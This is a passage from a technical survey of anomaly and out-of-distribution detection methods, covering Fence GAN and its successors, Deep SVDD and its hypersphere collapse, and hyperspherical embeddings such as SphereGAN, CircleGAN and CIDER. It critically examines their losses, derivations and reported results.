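Liu and Xiang (2020), in *How Does GAN-based Semi-supervised Learning Work?*, object that the argument against perfect generators is not rigorous. They prove that a network can keep its classification and still optimise the generated-or-real part of the objective with any fixed generator, so this possibility doesn't show that a bad generator is necessary. They expect the generator to be imperfect but its samples to still largely overlap the data. Their objection weakens the claim of necessity in *Good Semi-supervised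 Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, but that paper's proof about gaps does not use the disputed step.

An anomaly detector has no class labels and needs only the boundary between normal data and everything else. The optimal discriminator $D^*$ is 1 where there are only data and 0 where there are only generated samples, so generated samples placed all around the data would make its output drop at that boundary.

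### Three changes to the losses

*Fence GAN* (Ngo, Winarto and colleagues, 2019) keeps the two networks of an ordinary GAN and changes only the losses. The discriminator's output serves as the detector's score, with low outputs indicating anomalies.

The encirclement loss gives the generator a target score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where an ordinary generator tries to score as high as possible. For a batch of $N$ codes it is

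$$L_{\text{enc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\big|\alpha - D(G(z_i))\big|$$

A sample inside the data should score above the target $\alpha$ and one far outside should score below it, and both raise the loss. Because the logarithm in the loss falls without limit as a score approaches $\alpha$, a few samples that happen to score very close to $\alpha$ can dominate the average. One sample that scores 0.0001 away from $\alpha$ lowers the sum as much as four samples that score 0.1 away.

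The generator could satisfy this loss by putting every sample at the same spot on the edge. The dispersion loss therefore pushes samples away from their mean $\mu$:

$$L_{\text{disp}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|G(z_i)-\mu\|_2\right)^{-1}, \qquad L_G = L_{\text{enc}} + \beta L_{\text{disp}}$$

The last change concerns the discriminator. As the generated samples close in on the data, rejecting all of them would mean rejecting some real examples too. A weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes errors on generated samples count for less:

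$$L_D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-\log D(x_i) - \gamma\log(1-D(G(z_i)))\big]$$

### Five models in the plane

Ngo and colleagues first trained five models for 30,000 epochs each on points from a single Gaussian cloud in the plane. One worked and four failed:

| Model | Generated points | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Fence GAN, well tuned | tight ring around the cloud | high scores inside the ring, low scores outside |
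| Ordinary GAN | mixed with the data | similar scores inside and outside the cloud |
| Fence GAN, badly tuned | gathered in one small region | accepts most of the plane |
| Fence GAN, badly tuned | loose ring | boundary too far from the data |
| Fence GAN, badly tuned | mixed with the data | poor boundary |

In the successful run, the generated points approached the cloud from outside and stopped at its edge. The model whose points gathered in one region illustrates why the dispersion loss is necessary. The experiment shows that the method can work, but three of the four Fence GANs failed because of their settings. With two-dimensional data, a developer can see which failure has occurred and adjust the settings, but nobody can look at the whole boundary when the data are images.

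### Results on digits, photographs and network records

On MNIST, Ngo and colleagues used the held-out-class protocol, training on 80% of the normal images and testing on the other 20% plus every image of the held-out digit. They averaged AUPRC over three random seeds, and Fence GAN had the highest average on all but one digit. It also did well on 1, 7 and 9, where the reconstruction-based methods are weakest. A plausible reason is that its score does not add up pixel errors, so having few strokes does not by itself make a digit look normal.

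The comparison is less controlled than it looks, because Ngo and colleagues copied the results for AnoGAN, EGBAD and the variational autoencoder from the EGBAD paper. BDSG, a later method by other researchers, had a higher average AUPRC than Fence GAN on the same task.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used the same split and number of seeds but measured AUROC. Fence GAN scored at least 0.60 whichever class was held out, including birds, where GANomaly scored just above 0.50. The preprint describes Fence GAN as the best method on all but one class. In the conference version, Ngo, Kou and colleagues added ALAD to the comparison and dropped this claim. They still describe Fence GAN as the most accurate method across the three datasets, and say its CIFAR-10 results vary less from class to class than those of GANomaly and one version of ALAD.

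With ships held out, the detector still confused some anomalous and normal images. Its average output was 0.521 for ships and 0.505 for aeroplanes, which counted as normal, so it scored aeroplanes as slightly more anomalous than ships. The other eight normal classes averaged between 0.669 and 0.795. Many ships scored close to 1, as if they were clearly normal.

On KDD99, attacks again served as the normal data. The model trained on half of them, and the test set held the other half plus half of the ordinary traffic. Averaged over ten seeds, Fence GAN's F1 was 0.955 and ALAD's was 0.950. The preprint reports a spread of 0.02 across Fence GAN's seeds, so this lead is too small to show that Fence GAN is better.

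### How far out the target score puts the samples

Ngo and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each dataset. They describe $\alpha$ as marking the boundary, but the location of that boundary also depends on $\gamma$. Repeating the derivation of $D^*$ with the new weight gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+\gamma\,p_g(x)}$$

This equals $\alpha$ where generated samples are $(1-\alpha)/(\alpha\gamma)$ times as dense as the data. If every generated sample is to meet the target, the samples must occupy a region that holds the inverse of that ratio as its share of the data:

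| Dataset | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Required density ratio | Share of the data in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 30 | 0.1 | 90 | about 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% |
| KDD99 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% |

On MNIST, the settings push the generated samples into a region with very little data, as the name Fence GAN suggests. On CIFAR-10, a generator that imitates only half of the normal photographs would fully satisfy the encirclement loss. That loss doesn't require the samples to lie at the edge of the data, so only the dispersion loss pushes them outward.

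Real discriminators are smoother than this optimum and never reach it, but the CIFAR-10 results fit the calculation. Ngo and colleagues describe the generated images as relatively realistic, and the discriminator's scores for them spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 instead of settling at 0.5. The detector therefore probably did not work on CIFAR-10 by forming a tight fence of generated samples around the data.

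The study divides each dataset only into training and test sets, so it does not show how a developer who has no anomalies would tune $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

### Data in several clusters

The dispersion loss measures distance from a single centre, which suits data that form one round cloud. Suppose the normal data lie on a line in two clusters, from −11 to −9 and from 9 to 11. Samples spread evenly over the four edges have an average distance of 10 from the centre and a loss of 0.100. Samples at only the two outer edges have an average distance of 11 and a loss of 0.091. The loss is therefore lower when no samples lie at the inner edges, and an anomaly at 0 may then pass as normal.

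Even with one cluster, the dispersion loss does not guarantee that samples cover the whole boundary evenly. Samples split equally between two opposite points of a circle have the same average distance from the centre as samples spread all the way around it. The review *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2020) overstates the effect of the loss by describing it as producing even coverage. The review also mentions an alternative that trains a separate generator for each cluster.

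Dionelis, Yaghoobi and Tsaftaris (2021), in *Boundary of Distribution Support Generator (BDSG)*, tested Fence GAN on two clusters in the plane and found that it left the boundary between them incomplete. They blame its attempt to learn the data distribution and its edge at the same time. Their own method learns the distribution first, using an invertible network that provides a density, and then trains a second generator to find the edge. It replaces the distance from a centre with a comparison of pairs. For a generator $B$, the scattering term is the average over all pairs of

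$$\frac{\|z_i-z_j\|_2}{\|B(z_i)-B(z_j)\|_2}$$

If two different codes give nearly the same sample, this ratio becomes very large. A generator that produced only two points on opposite sides of a circle would no longer satisfy the loss, because many codes would map to each point. Without this term, BDSG suffered from mode collapse.

The same researchers then built two versions on GANs. TailGAN, which Dionelis and colleagues (2021) describe in *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)*, starts from a GAN that can estimate a density $p_g$. It copies the generator's weights into a second generator $T$, so $T$ starts inside the data and moves outwards. For each code, $T$ minimises

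$$p_g(T(z)) + w_d \min_j\|T(z)-x_j\| + w_e\,p_g(T(z))\log p_g(T(z)) + w_s S(z)$$

The first term moves samples to where data are rare, and the second keeps them near some training example $x_j$. The third encourages varied samples. $S$ is the scattering term with squared distances.

Much of the evidence for TailGAN consists of average losses. After training on CIFAR-10, its distance term averaged 218 on CIFAR-10 and 516 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. Averages can differ this much even when the distances for many individual images overlap. Dionelis and colleagues also report that this distance rises 2.3-fold on CIFAR-100 for TailGAN but only 1.1-fold for Fence GAN. Fence GAN does not use distance as its anomaly score, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model detects more anomalies.

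OMASGAN does not need a density. Dionelis and colleagues (2021), in *OMASGAN*, train it in stages:

1. Train an ordinary GAN, with generator $G$, on the normal data.
2. Train a boundary generator $B$ to minimise $-m(B,G)+\lambda_1 d(B,G)+\lambda_2 s(B)$. Here $m$ measures how much the two distributions differ, $d$ is the distance from each sample of $B$ to the nearest sample of $G$, and $s$ is the scattering term. $B$ therefore produces samples unlike those of $G$ but close to them.
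3. Train a new generator $G'$ to imitate the data while avoiding the samples of $B$.
4. Train a final discriminator to separate the samples of $B$ from real data and samples of $G'$.

The anomaly score adds the final discriminator's output to a measure of how far the input lies from the distribution of $G'$. Mean AUROC under the held-out-class protocol rose at each stage:

| Dataset | First GAN only | After retraining the generator | Complete method |
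|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

These gains are good evidence that the boundary samples help, and Dionelis and colleagues chose the settings using only normal validation data. The CIFAR-10 results still differed by about 0.05 between seeds.

The lead over other methods is less certain. In the main comparison, OMASGAN scored 0.85 on MNIST, at least 0.24 more than every rival, which puts GANomaly at 0.61 or lower. But Han and colleagues measured 0.768 for GANomaly with each digit held out, and 0.830 for their ensemble. Part of the gap may come from batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. Dionelis and colleagues made GANomaly use statistics from the training set for this step instead of the test set. That is a fair condition, since a deployed detector can't wait for a whole test set, but it makes the lead depend on more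 than the boundary samples.

### ALGAN: unusual codes and an ordinary generator

ALGAN changes only the discriminator's training. Murase and Fukumizu give 56% of the weight on artificial samples to new samples from ordinary codes, and the remaining 44% to samples from unusual codes and samples stored from earlier in training.

In a test with two-dimensional data, ALGAN's samples from unusual codes surrounded the normal samples, although no loss term required this. With images, the developer controls the distance only through the spread of the codes. An ordinary code of 100 numbers has a length close to 10, and one with a standard deviation of 4 has a length close to 40, so the two sets of codes hardly ever overlap. ALGAN therefore uses codes at a roughly fixed distance outside the usual ones instead of searching for the edge. The resulting images look only slightly degraded.

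The AUROC depends on the size of the jump and on other settings. On the bottles in MVTec-AD, it was 0.859 when the jump had a standard deviation of 2, 0.948 with 4 and 0.917 with 8. Drawing new codes every epoch instead of every second epoch reduced it from 0.948 to 0.813. Changing the balance between the kinds of artificial samples could lower it to 0.656. Murase and Fukumizu used the same main settings on all their datasets, which is an advantage over Fence GAN, but comparing settings by AUROC requires defective examples.

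ALGAN also did worse than a reconstruction-based GAN on screws and hazelnuts, which lie at a different angle in each photograph. Murase and Fukumizu suggest that the large changes from rotation hide the small changes from a defect. *Towards Multiple Missing Values-resistant Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) presents a method for finding anomalies in networks of linked records. The method takes its codes from a thin shell just outside the normal region, because codes from further away can give trivial outliers.

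### Corrupted data in place of a generator

Tong, Wolf and Krishnaswamy (2019), in *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators*, use no generator. Their Lipschitz Anomaly Discriminator (LAD) is the critic of a Wasserstein GAN, trained to give high outputs to normal data and low outputs to corrupted copies. They corrupt images by cutting them into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and shuffling the patches. They found that this worked better than using samples from a generator.

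Because LAD limits the critic's slope, the optimal critic is guaranteed to give corrupted points far enough from the data a lower output than any normal point. An ordinary discriminator lacks this guarantee. LAD's optimal critic would give a low output to the extreme outlier that an ordinary discriminator rates as more real than the data, provided the corruption produces points like it.

For other anomalies, the guarantee depends on how well the corruption resembles them. With $P$ for the normal data, $A$ for the true anomalies and $C$ for the corrupted data, the Wasserstein distances satisfy

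$$|W(P,A)-W(P,C)| \le W(A,C)$$

A 7 among 1s looks nothing like a 1 cut into shuffled patches, so $W(A,C)$ may be large and the bound loose.

Tong and colleagues tested LAD on MNIST with the one-class protocol and three initialisations, mixing some images of other digits into the training set. The values are mean AUROC:

| Share of other digits in training | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
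| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.868 | 0.832 |
| LAD | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.923 | 0.901 |
| Both combined | 0.981 | 0.965 | 0.936 | 0.912 |

LAD performs worse than the autoencoder on clean data, but its performance drops much less when the training set contains anomalies. An autoencoder can learn to reconstruct a few anomalies in its training set, and it then reconstructs similar ones well too. On CIFAR-10, LAD alone averaged only 0.565, and the combination averaged 0.635. The corruption is easy to choose and needs no adversarial training, but the critic evidently learns little from shuffled patches about how kinds of object differ.

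### Can samples cover a boundary in many dimensions?

Seven samples are enough to put every point on a circle of radius 1 within 0.5 of a sample. The same coverage of a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, takes more than $10^{200}$ samples. Fence GAN's discriminator received only about five million generated samples during its 100 epochs on MNIST.

Fence GAN's generator cannot enclose the data, however long it trains, because its samples can vary in at most as many independent directions as its input code has numbers. The code has 200 numbers for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and 256 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 colour values. A surface that encloses a region of 784-dimensional space must vary in 783 independent directions, far more than the 200 available to the MNIST generator.

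Normal images do not fill pixel space, and a detector may not need generated samples along their whole boundary, as long as the discriminator generalises to the gaps between samples. Dai and colleagues' proof applies the coverage condition to the network's features, which can have far fewer dimensions than the image. But the network learns those features during training, and an unfamiliar anomaly may not differ from normal data in them.

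Placing samples precisely is difficult even where coverage is easy: on two-dimensional data with two clusters, about 80% of BDSG's generated points fell within the intended low-density band. Recent work on time series also suggests that a single thin boundary is the wrong target. *BoundAD* (2026) starts from a pretrained reconstruction network and uses reinforcement learning to choose the direction and size of each step away from the normal data, on the premise that samples too far out leave the boundary loose. *TPA-AD* (2026), which detects bearing faults, balances pseudo-anomalies of different strengths, and removing that balance slightly lowered every performance measure.

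## Embedding normal data in a hypersphere

Fence GAN and its successors are meant to mark the boundary of the normal data in image space, where it has hundreds of dimensions. A network can instead map each input to a short vector, its embedding, so that the detector can draw the boundary among the embeddings. The term "hypersphere" is used for two quite different designs of this kind. One pulls the embeddings of normal data into a small ball and scores an input by its distance from the centre, so the sphere separates normal data from anomalies. The other puts every embedding, normal or not, on the surface of a sphere, where embeddings can differ only in direction and the detector needs a further rule to tell normal data from anomalies.

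### From a kernel method to Deep SVDD

Support vector data description (SVDD, 2004) fits the smallest ball that holds most of the normal data after a fixed transformation of the inputs. Deep SVDD, introduced in *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018), replaces the fixed transformation with a neural network $\phi$ trained together with the ball.

The original problem has a centre $c$, a radius $R$ and an allowance $\xi_i$ for each of the $n$ training inputs that lies outside the ball:

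$$\min\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{with}\quad \|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2 \le R^2+\xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

For a given ball, the cheapest allowance is zero for a point inside and the excess $\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2-R^2$ for a point outside. Substituting these values removes the constraints. Adding a penalty on large network weights $W^\ell$ then gives the Deep SVDD objective:

$$\min_{R,W}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \max\{0,\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2-R^2\} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell\|W^\ell\|_F^2$$

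Suppose the network outputs two numbers, the centre is (1, 1), $\nu$ is 0.3, and five training inputs have these embeddings:

| Embedding | Squared distance to the centre |
|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9) | 0.02 |
| (1.2, 1.1) | 0.05 |
| (0.9, 0.8) | 0.05 |
| (0.7, 1.1) | 0.10 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.50 |

Ignoring the weight penalty, the objective is 0.383 for $R^2 = 0.05$, 0.367 for $R^2 = 0.10$ and 0.500 for $R^2 = 0.50$. The best ball has $R^2 = 0.10$ and leaves out the last point. In general, enlarging the ball lowers the objective as long as more than a fraction $\nu$ of the training data lies outside it, so at most a fraction $\nu$ ends up outside the final ball. Training alternates between adjusting the weights for several epochs with the radius fixed, which pulls (1.5, 1.5) inwards, and recomputing the radius.

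If nearly all the training data are normal, Ruff and colleagues recommend a simpler version without a radius, which minimises the average squared distance to the centre. Both versions use the same anomaly score:

$$s(x) = \|\phi(x)-c\|^2$$

A new input with the embedding (0.8, 1.2) scores 0.08 and lies inside the ball. One with the embedding (2, 0) scores 2.00, and the detector flags it. Scoring takes one pass through the network and needs no stored training data.

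The objective is computed only on normal data, so it does not push anomalies out of the ball. Ruff and colleagues argue that the network must extract what normal inputs have in common to bring them all close to the centre, and that inputs without these features should land elsewhere. This is plausible, but the objective does not guarantee it.

### Collapse to a single point

The objective also has a perfect but useless solution. If the last layer computes $Wh+b$ from the previous layer's output $h$, training can set $W$ to zero and $b$ to the centre, (1, 1). Every input then maps to the centre and the radius shrinks to zero, so photographs of food and selfies all score 0.

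The network can learn to map every input to the centre of the hypersphere, which Ruff and colleagues call hypersphere collapse. They prove that this can happen in two ways. If training can move the centre, setting all the weights to zero is optimal, because the network's output is then constant and the centre can move to match it. If the centre is fixed but a hidden layer has a bias term, the network can still learn to output the centre for every input. They therefore run some training data through the untrained network, fix the centre at the mean of the embeddings and leave out all bias terms. The activation functions should also be unbounded, because a bounded unit can saturate at a constant value and act as a bias.

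Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, point out that a network without biases may learn worse features. They allow biases and add one of two penalties. The first asks an extra layer to predict random binary labels, which training redraws at every step. The second applies when the embeddings in a batch become too similar. With $v$ for their variance, averaged over the dimensions, and $d$ for a threshold, it is

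$$L_{\text{var}} = \max\{0,\, d - v\}$$

The variance penalty acts directly on collapse, since identical embeddings have $v = 0$, but it weakens over time because Chong and colleagues divide $d$ by 10 at regular intervals. The random-label penalty acts less directly. The labels are unpredictable, so the lowest average loss is $\log 2$, and even a collapsed network can reach it by giving both labels a probability of 1/2. If this penalty works, it must be because the constantly changing labels disturb training before the network settles.

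Other remedies give the network a second task that it cannot do after a collapse. *DASVDD* (2021) adds a decoder that has to reconstruct the input from the embedding, which is impossible if all inputs share one embedding. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few labelled anomalies and requires them to lie outside a second, larger ball. The loss falls as the gap between the balls grows, so a solution that separates the labelled anomalies has a lower loss than one that maps everything to the centre. This remedy is sound, but it does not suit a developer who has only normal data.

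Chong and colleagues compare collapse in Deep SVDD to mode collapse in GANs. But when a GAN's generator produces only one kind of sample, the discriminator can learn to reject it. Deep SVDD has no discriminator, and its loss is lowest when the collapse is complete.

### Empty regions inside the ball

Even without a collapse, the ball can describe the normal data poorly. Suppose the normal embeddings lie on the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and the centre is (0, 0). A ball with radius 1 holds them all, but most of it is empty. An anomaly at (0, 0.5) scores 0.25, while the normal input at (1, 0) scores 1. No radius can include that normal input and exclude the anomaly, because the anomaly is closer to the centre.

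In *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023) trained Deep SVDD to embed a set of thyroid data in the plane. They found that a large part of the ball held no normal data, but a smaller ball would have excluded many normal points.

Their remedy is to choose the shape of the embeddings in advance. They draw random points from a target distribution, such as an evenly filled ball, and train an encoder $f$ so that its embeddings of normal data match them. The measure of the mismatch is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average similarities between points:

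$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(u,u')} + \overline{k(t,t')} - 2\,\overline{k(u,t)}, \qquad k(a,b)=e^{-\gamma\|a-b\|^2}$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are different embeddings, $t$ and $t'$ are different target points, and the bars denote averages over all pairs. If the embeddings leave part of the target region empty, the target points there are similar to each other but not to any embedding, which raises the value. A decoder also has to reconstruct the inputs. Without the decoder, the encoder could turn almost any data into the target distribution and lose the information that separates normal inputs from anomalies. OCGAN uses a discriminator to fill its latent cube for a similar reason, but Xiao and colleagues avoid one because adversarial training can be unstable.

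They tested four targets: a truncated Gaussian in a ball, an evenly filled ball, the space between two concentric spheres, and the surface of a sphere. The surface did best in most of their experiments. Its anomaly score is $\big|\,\|f(x)\|-r\,\big|$, the distance from $f(x)$ to the surface of radius $r$, so an input mapped to the centre now counts as highly anomalous.

Xiao and colleagues attribute this result to compactness, since a surface has no volume and the density of points on it is therefore infinite. But a single point also has no volume, and mapping all the data to one point is a collapse. The geometry of high dimensions may be a better explanation. In an evenly filled ball with 128 dimensions, only about one point in 700,000 is closer to the centre than nine tenths of the radius. Normal data that fill the ball evenly are therefore nearly all close to its surface, yet under the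 score that Xiao and colleagues use for this target, $\|f(x)\|$, the almost empty centre still counts as the most normal place.

### An adversarial autoencoder with a Deep SVDD prior

A GAN's discriminator could address both problems. If it compares the embeddings of normal data with random points spread through a ball, it can easily detect when the embeddings have collapsed or left a large gap, which the encoder then has to correct.

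Jo and Lee (2021), in *One-Class Classification for Wafer Map using Adversarial Autoencoder with DSVDD Prior*, built a detector of this kind for semiconductor factories. A wafer map is an image that marks the faulty chips on a silicon wafer, and patterns such as a ring or a scratch indicate which production step went wrong. Their network is an adversarial autoencoder, in which an encoder and decoder reconstruct the map while a discriminator compares the encoder's codes with random vectors from a chosen distribution, the prior. They combine this with the Deep SVDD loss and take the prior from Deep SVDD's ball:

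$$z = c + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; \frac{s^2R^2}{N}\,I\right)$$

For a code of $N$ numbers, the average squared distance of $z$ from the centre is $s^2R^2$, so the scale $s$ determines whether most of the random vectors fall inside the ball, near its surface or outside it. The discriminator uses the vectors inside as examples of where codes should be. Jo and Lee give the opposite label to vectors outside the ball, so the encoder learns to avoid that region. If the code is long, nearly all the vectors lie at a distance close to $sR$ from the centre, and the prior is a thin shell instead of a filled ball.

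Jo and Lee trained on 117,944 maps without a defect pattern and tested on another 14,744 such maps and 12,762 maps with a pattern. The anomaly score is the model's total loss. The shares of normal maps in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report, and the first row is a trivial detector for comparison.

| Detector | Defective maps flagged | Normal maps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
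| Flag every map | 100% | 100% | 0.634 |
| Deep SVDD | 88% | 87% | 0.610 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 87% | 56% | 0.688 |
| With Deep SVDD prior, $s = 0.8$ | 99.8% | 99% | 0.636 |
| With Deep SVDD prior, $s = 1$ | 82% | 45% | 0.703 |
| With Deep SVDD prior, $s = 1.2$ | 74% | 38% | 0.682 |

The combination has the highest F1, but flagging every map as defective would give 0.634, because defects make up 46% of the test set. A detector that stops 45% of the good wafers would be little use in a factory.

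The comparison with Deep SVDD is also unfair. Jo and Lee gave Deep SVDD a fixed threshold of 0, and it flagged nearly everything. For the other models, they chose the threshold with the best F1 on validation data that included defects. Deep SVDD might have done much better with a threshold chosen the same way.

The plain adversarial autoencoder is a fairer comparison, and the combination beats it by 0.015. However, the two models differ in the prior, the labels for the random vectors and the Deep SVDD loss, and Jo and Lee did not test these changes separately. They also did not test an autoencoder with the Deep SVDD loss and no discriminator, so their results can't show that adversarial training contributed anything to the ball.

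### A ball around one generator's images

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *What can Discriminator do?*, use a GAN to provide the features for the hypersphere, in order to recognise stolen generators. The owner of a generator suspects that someone else's online service runs a copy of it, but can only obtain images from the service and can't choose the random codes. The normal data are therefore images from the owner's generator, and the anomalies are images from other generators.

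A discriminator separates real images from those of its own generator, but its boundary is flat and extends indefinitely. *Single-Model Attribution of Generative Models Through Final-Layer Inversion* (2023), which applies a relative of Deep SVDD to a similar task, likewise distinguishes classifiers, whose regions are unbounded, from anomaly detectors, which are meant to enclose the normal data in a bounded region. If the boundary is a hypersphere, embeddings far from its center in any direction count as anomalous. The hypersphere doesn't bound the set of accepted images, though, because the network may still map a very unusual image to a point near the center.

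The method has four steps:

1. Train the GAN with an additional term that rewards the discriminator for features that correlate with the image's latent code. Huang and colleagues found that the features otherwise tend to become uninformative as the discriminator's output approaches a constant.
2. Remove the discriminator's last layer, run generated images through the rest and fix the centre at the mean of their features.
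3. Continue training these layers on generated images with the Deep SVDD objective.
4. Compare the scores of 500 images from the suspicious service with those of the owner's images. An AUROC below 0.60 means that the two sets are hard to tell apart, so the owner claims the generator.

Starting from a trained discriminator makes collapse rare, according to Huang and colleagues, because the features give a meaningful centre from the outset. To see how much the discriminator matters, they trained the same ball from a network with random weights:

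| Starting network | AUROC, same generator | AUROC, different generators |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.519 | 0.572 |
| Trained discriminator | 0.502 | 0.756 |

The first column should be close to 0.5 and the second as high as possible. The objective is the same in both rows, so the improvement of 0.184 must come from the discriminator's features and the centre computed from them. This is good evidence that the usefulness of a hypersphere depends on the features it is built on. It does not show that the features have to come from a GAN, because Huang and colleagues did not try starting from a network trained another way.

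The AUROC exceeded 0.80 between different modern generators such as StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3, but was only about 0.60 for two GANs that differed only in their random starting weights. These values are high enough to judge 500 images together, but a detector judging a single image would make many mistakes at an AUROC of 0.756.

The features also respond little to changes in image quality. After blurring, compression, added noise or cropping, images from the owner's generator still had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57. This helps when thieves try to disguise their copies. In OOD detection, the same insensitivity would suit an object recogniser that should tolerate such changes but not an inspection system that has to detect them.

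### SphereGAN and CircleGAN

Some GANs use the surface of a sphere inside the critic to make training more stable. Park and Kwon (2019), in *Sphere Generative Adversarial Network Based on Geometric Moment Matching*, introduced SphereGAN. Its critic turns an image into a vector $u$ and places it on the sphere by inverse stereographic projection, the reverse of the way a map-maker can flatten a globe by drawing lines from the north pole:

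$$\Pi(u) = \left(\frac{2u}{\|u\|^2+1},\; \frac{\|u\|^2-1}{\|u\|^2+1}\right)$$

The zero vector goes to the south pole, vectors of length 1 to the equator, and very long vectors close to the north pole. The distance from the north pole along the surface is $d(u) = 2\arctan(1/\|u\|)$, so it falls from 3.14 for the zero vector to 1.57 for length 1 and 0.20 for length 10. Training compares powers of this distance for real and generated images:

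$$\min_G\max_D \sum_{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[d(D(x))^r\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[d(D(G(z)))^r\big]\Big)$$

The average of the $r$-th power is the $r$-th moment. Higher moments can differ even when the averages are equal. For example, distances of 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2, but their squares average 5 instead of 4. Since no distance exceeds $\pi$, the critic cannot widen the gap without limit. A Wasserstein GAN uses a Lipschitz constraint to prevent this.

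Using $d$ as an anomaly score would rank inputs by their distance from the centre of a ball at the origin, as Deep SVDD does, so the sphere would make no difference to the ranking. This is because $d$ depends only on the length of $u$, and the critic moves real images away from the north pole, towards $u = 0$.

CircleGAN, from Shim and Cho (2020), in *CircleGAN*, uses the surface differently. They object that SphereGAN's projection crowds many images around the north pole and leaves much of the sphere unused. Their critic subtracts a learned centre from each embedding and divides by the length, which gives a unit vector $v$. A second learned vector $p$ marks a pole. The critic scores an image by

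$$s_{\text{real}}(v) = -\frac{|\langle v,p\rangle|}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ normalises the scale. The score is highest on the great circle halfway between the two poles and lowest at the poles. With $p = (0, 0, 1)$, for example, the embedding (1, 0, 0) lies on the great circle and (0.6, 0, 0.8) is well on the way to a pole. Training moves real images towards the great circle and generated ones towards the poles. The great circle is the longest circle around the axis, so it leaves room for many kinds of real image, which in turn should encourage a more varied generator.

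This layout has a serious weakness for detection because almost the whole surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. If the critic's embedding of an unfamiliar image points in an arbitrary direction, it will probably fall near the great circle and look real. Dividing by the length also hides whether an embedding was unusually long or short.

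Neither paper tests OOD detection. Park and Kwon generated images after training on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and photographs of bedrooms, while Shim and Cho measured how realistic and varied their generated images were. Their good results are therefore not evidence that either critic can recognise OOD inputs.

### Spreading classes over the surface

Detectors that do use the surface successfully need no GAN, but most of them need class labels. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, present one called CIDER. It scales every embedding $z$ to length 1 and gives each of $C$ classes a prototype $\mu_j$, a running average of the class's embeddings, also scaled to length 1. Training minimises two losses:

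$$L_{\text{comp}} = -\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,\log\frac{e^{z_i^\top\mu_{c(i)}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_i^\top\mu_j/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{dis}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{k}\,\log\,\operatorname*{mean}_{j\ne k}\, e^{\mu_k^\top\mu_j/\tau}$$

Here $i$ runs over the training inputs, and $j$ and $k$ run over the classes.

The compactness loss pulls each embedding towards the prototype of its class $c(i)$, and the dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart. The constant $\tau$ controls how sensitive the losses are to differences in angle. A new input is classified as OOD if it is far from its nearest neighbours among the training embeddings. Suppose the normal classes include cats and dogs, and the input is a fox. Its embedding is likely to fall between the two classes, and a wider gap between them makes the fox easier to recognise as OOD.

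Ming and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 and averaged the results over five OOD datasets:

| Method | Embeddings trained on the sphere | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | no | 0.831 | 0.753 |
| SSD+ | yes | 0.672 | 0.859 |
| KNN+ | yes | 0.602 | 0.861 |
| CIDER | yes | 0.469 | 0.877 |

KNN+ and CIDER use the same network, sphere and nearest-neighbour score, so CIDER's lower FPR95 (0.469, compared with 0.602 for KNN+) comes from how training arranges the classes on the sphere's surface.

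The benefit of the dispersion loss varies between datasets. Adding it to the compactness loss raised the average AUROC from 0.857 to 0.877. Most of this gain came from LSUN, a set of scene photographs, where the AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.963. On Places365, another set of scenes, it fell from 0.796 to 0.734, slightly below the plain classifier's 0.742. Spreading the classes apart can evidently make some OOD inputs harder to detect. The dispersion loss alone was close to useless, with an average AUROC of 0.541.

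How far apart can the prototypes get? The sum of $K$ unit vectors cannot have a negative squared length, so

$$0 \le \Big\|\sum_i\mu_i\Big\|^2 = K + \sum_{i\ne j}\mu_i^\top\mu_j$$

and the average of $\mu_i^\top\mu_j$ over different classes is at least $-1/(K-1)$. For ten classes, the best possible arrangement has an angle of 96.4 degrees between every two prototypes. CIDER's average on CIFAR-10 was 87.5 degrees.

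*Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) computes the best arrangement of class prototypes before training and keeps it fixed while the encoder learns to place each class around its prototype. In the paper's comparison on CIFAR-100, this method had an FPR95 of 0.435, against 0.489 for CIDER, and took about half the training time. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.874 for CIDER to 0.878. CIDER's own paper reports an FPR95 of 0.469, which would reduce the advantage to 0.034.

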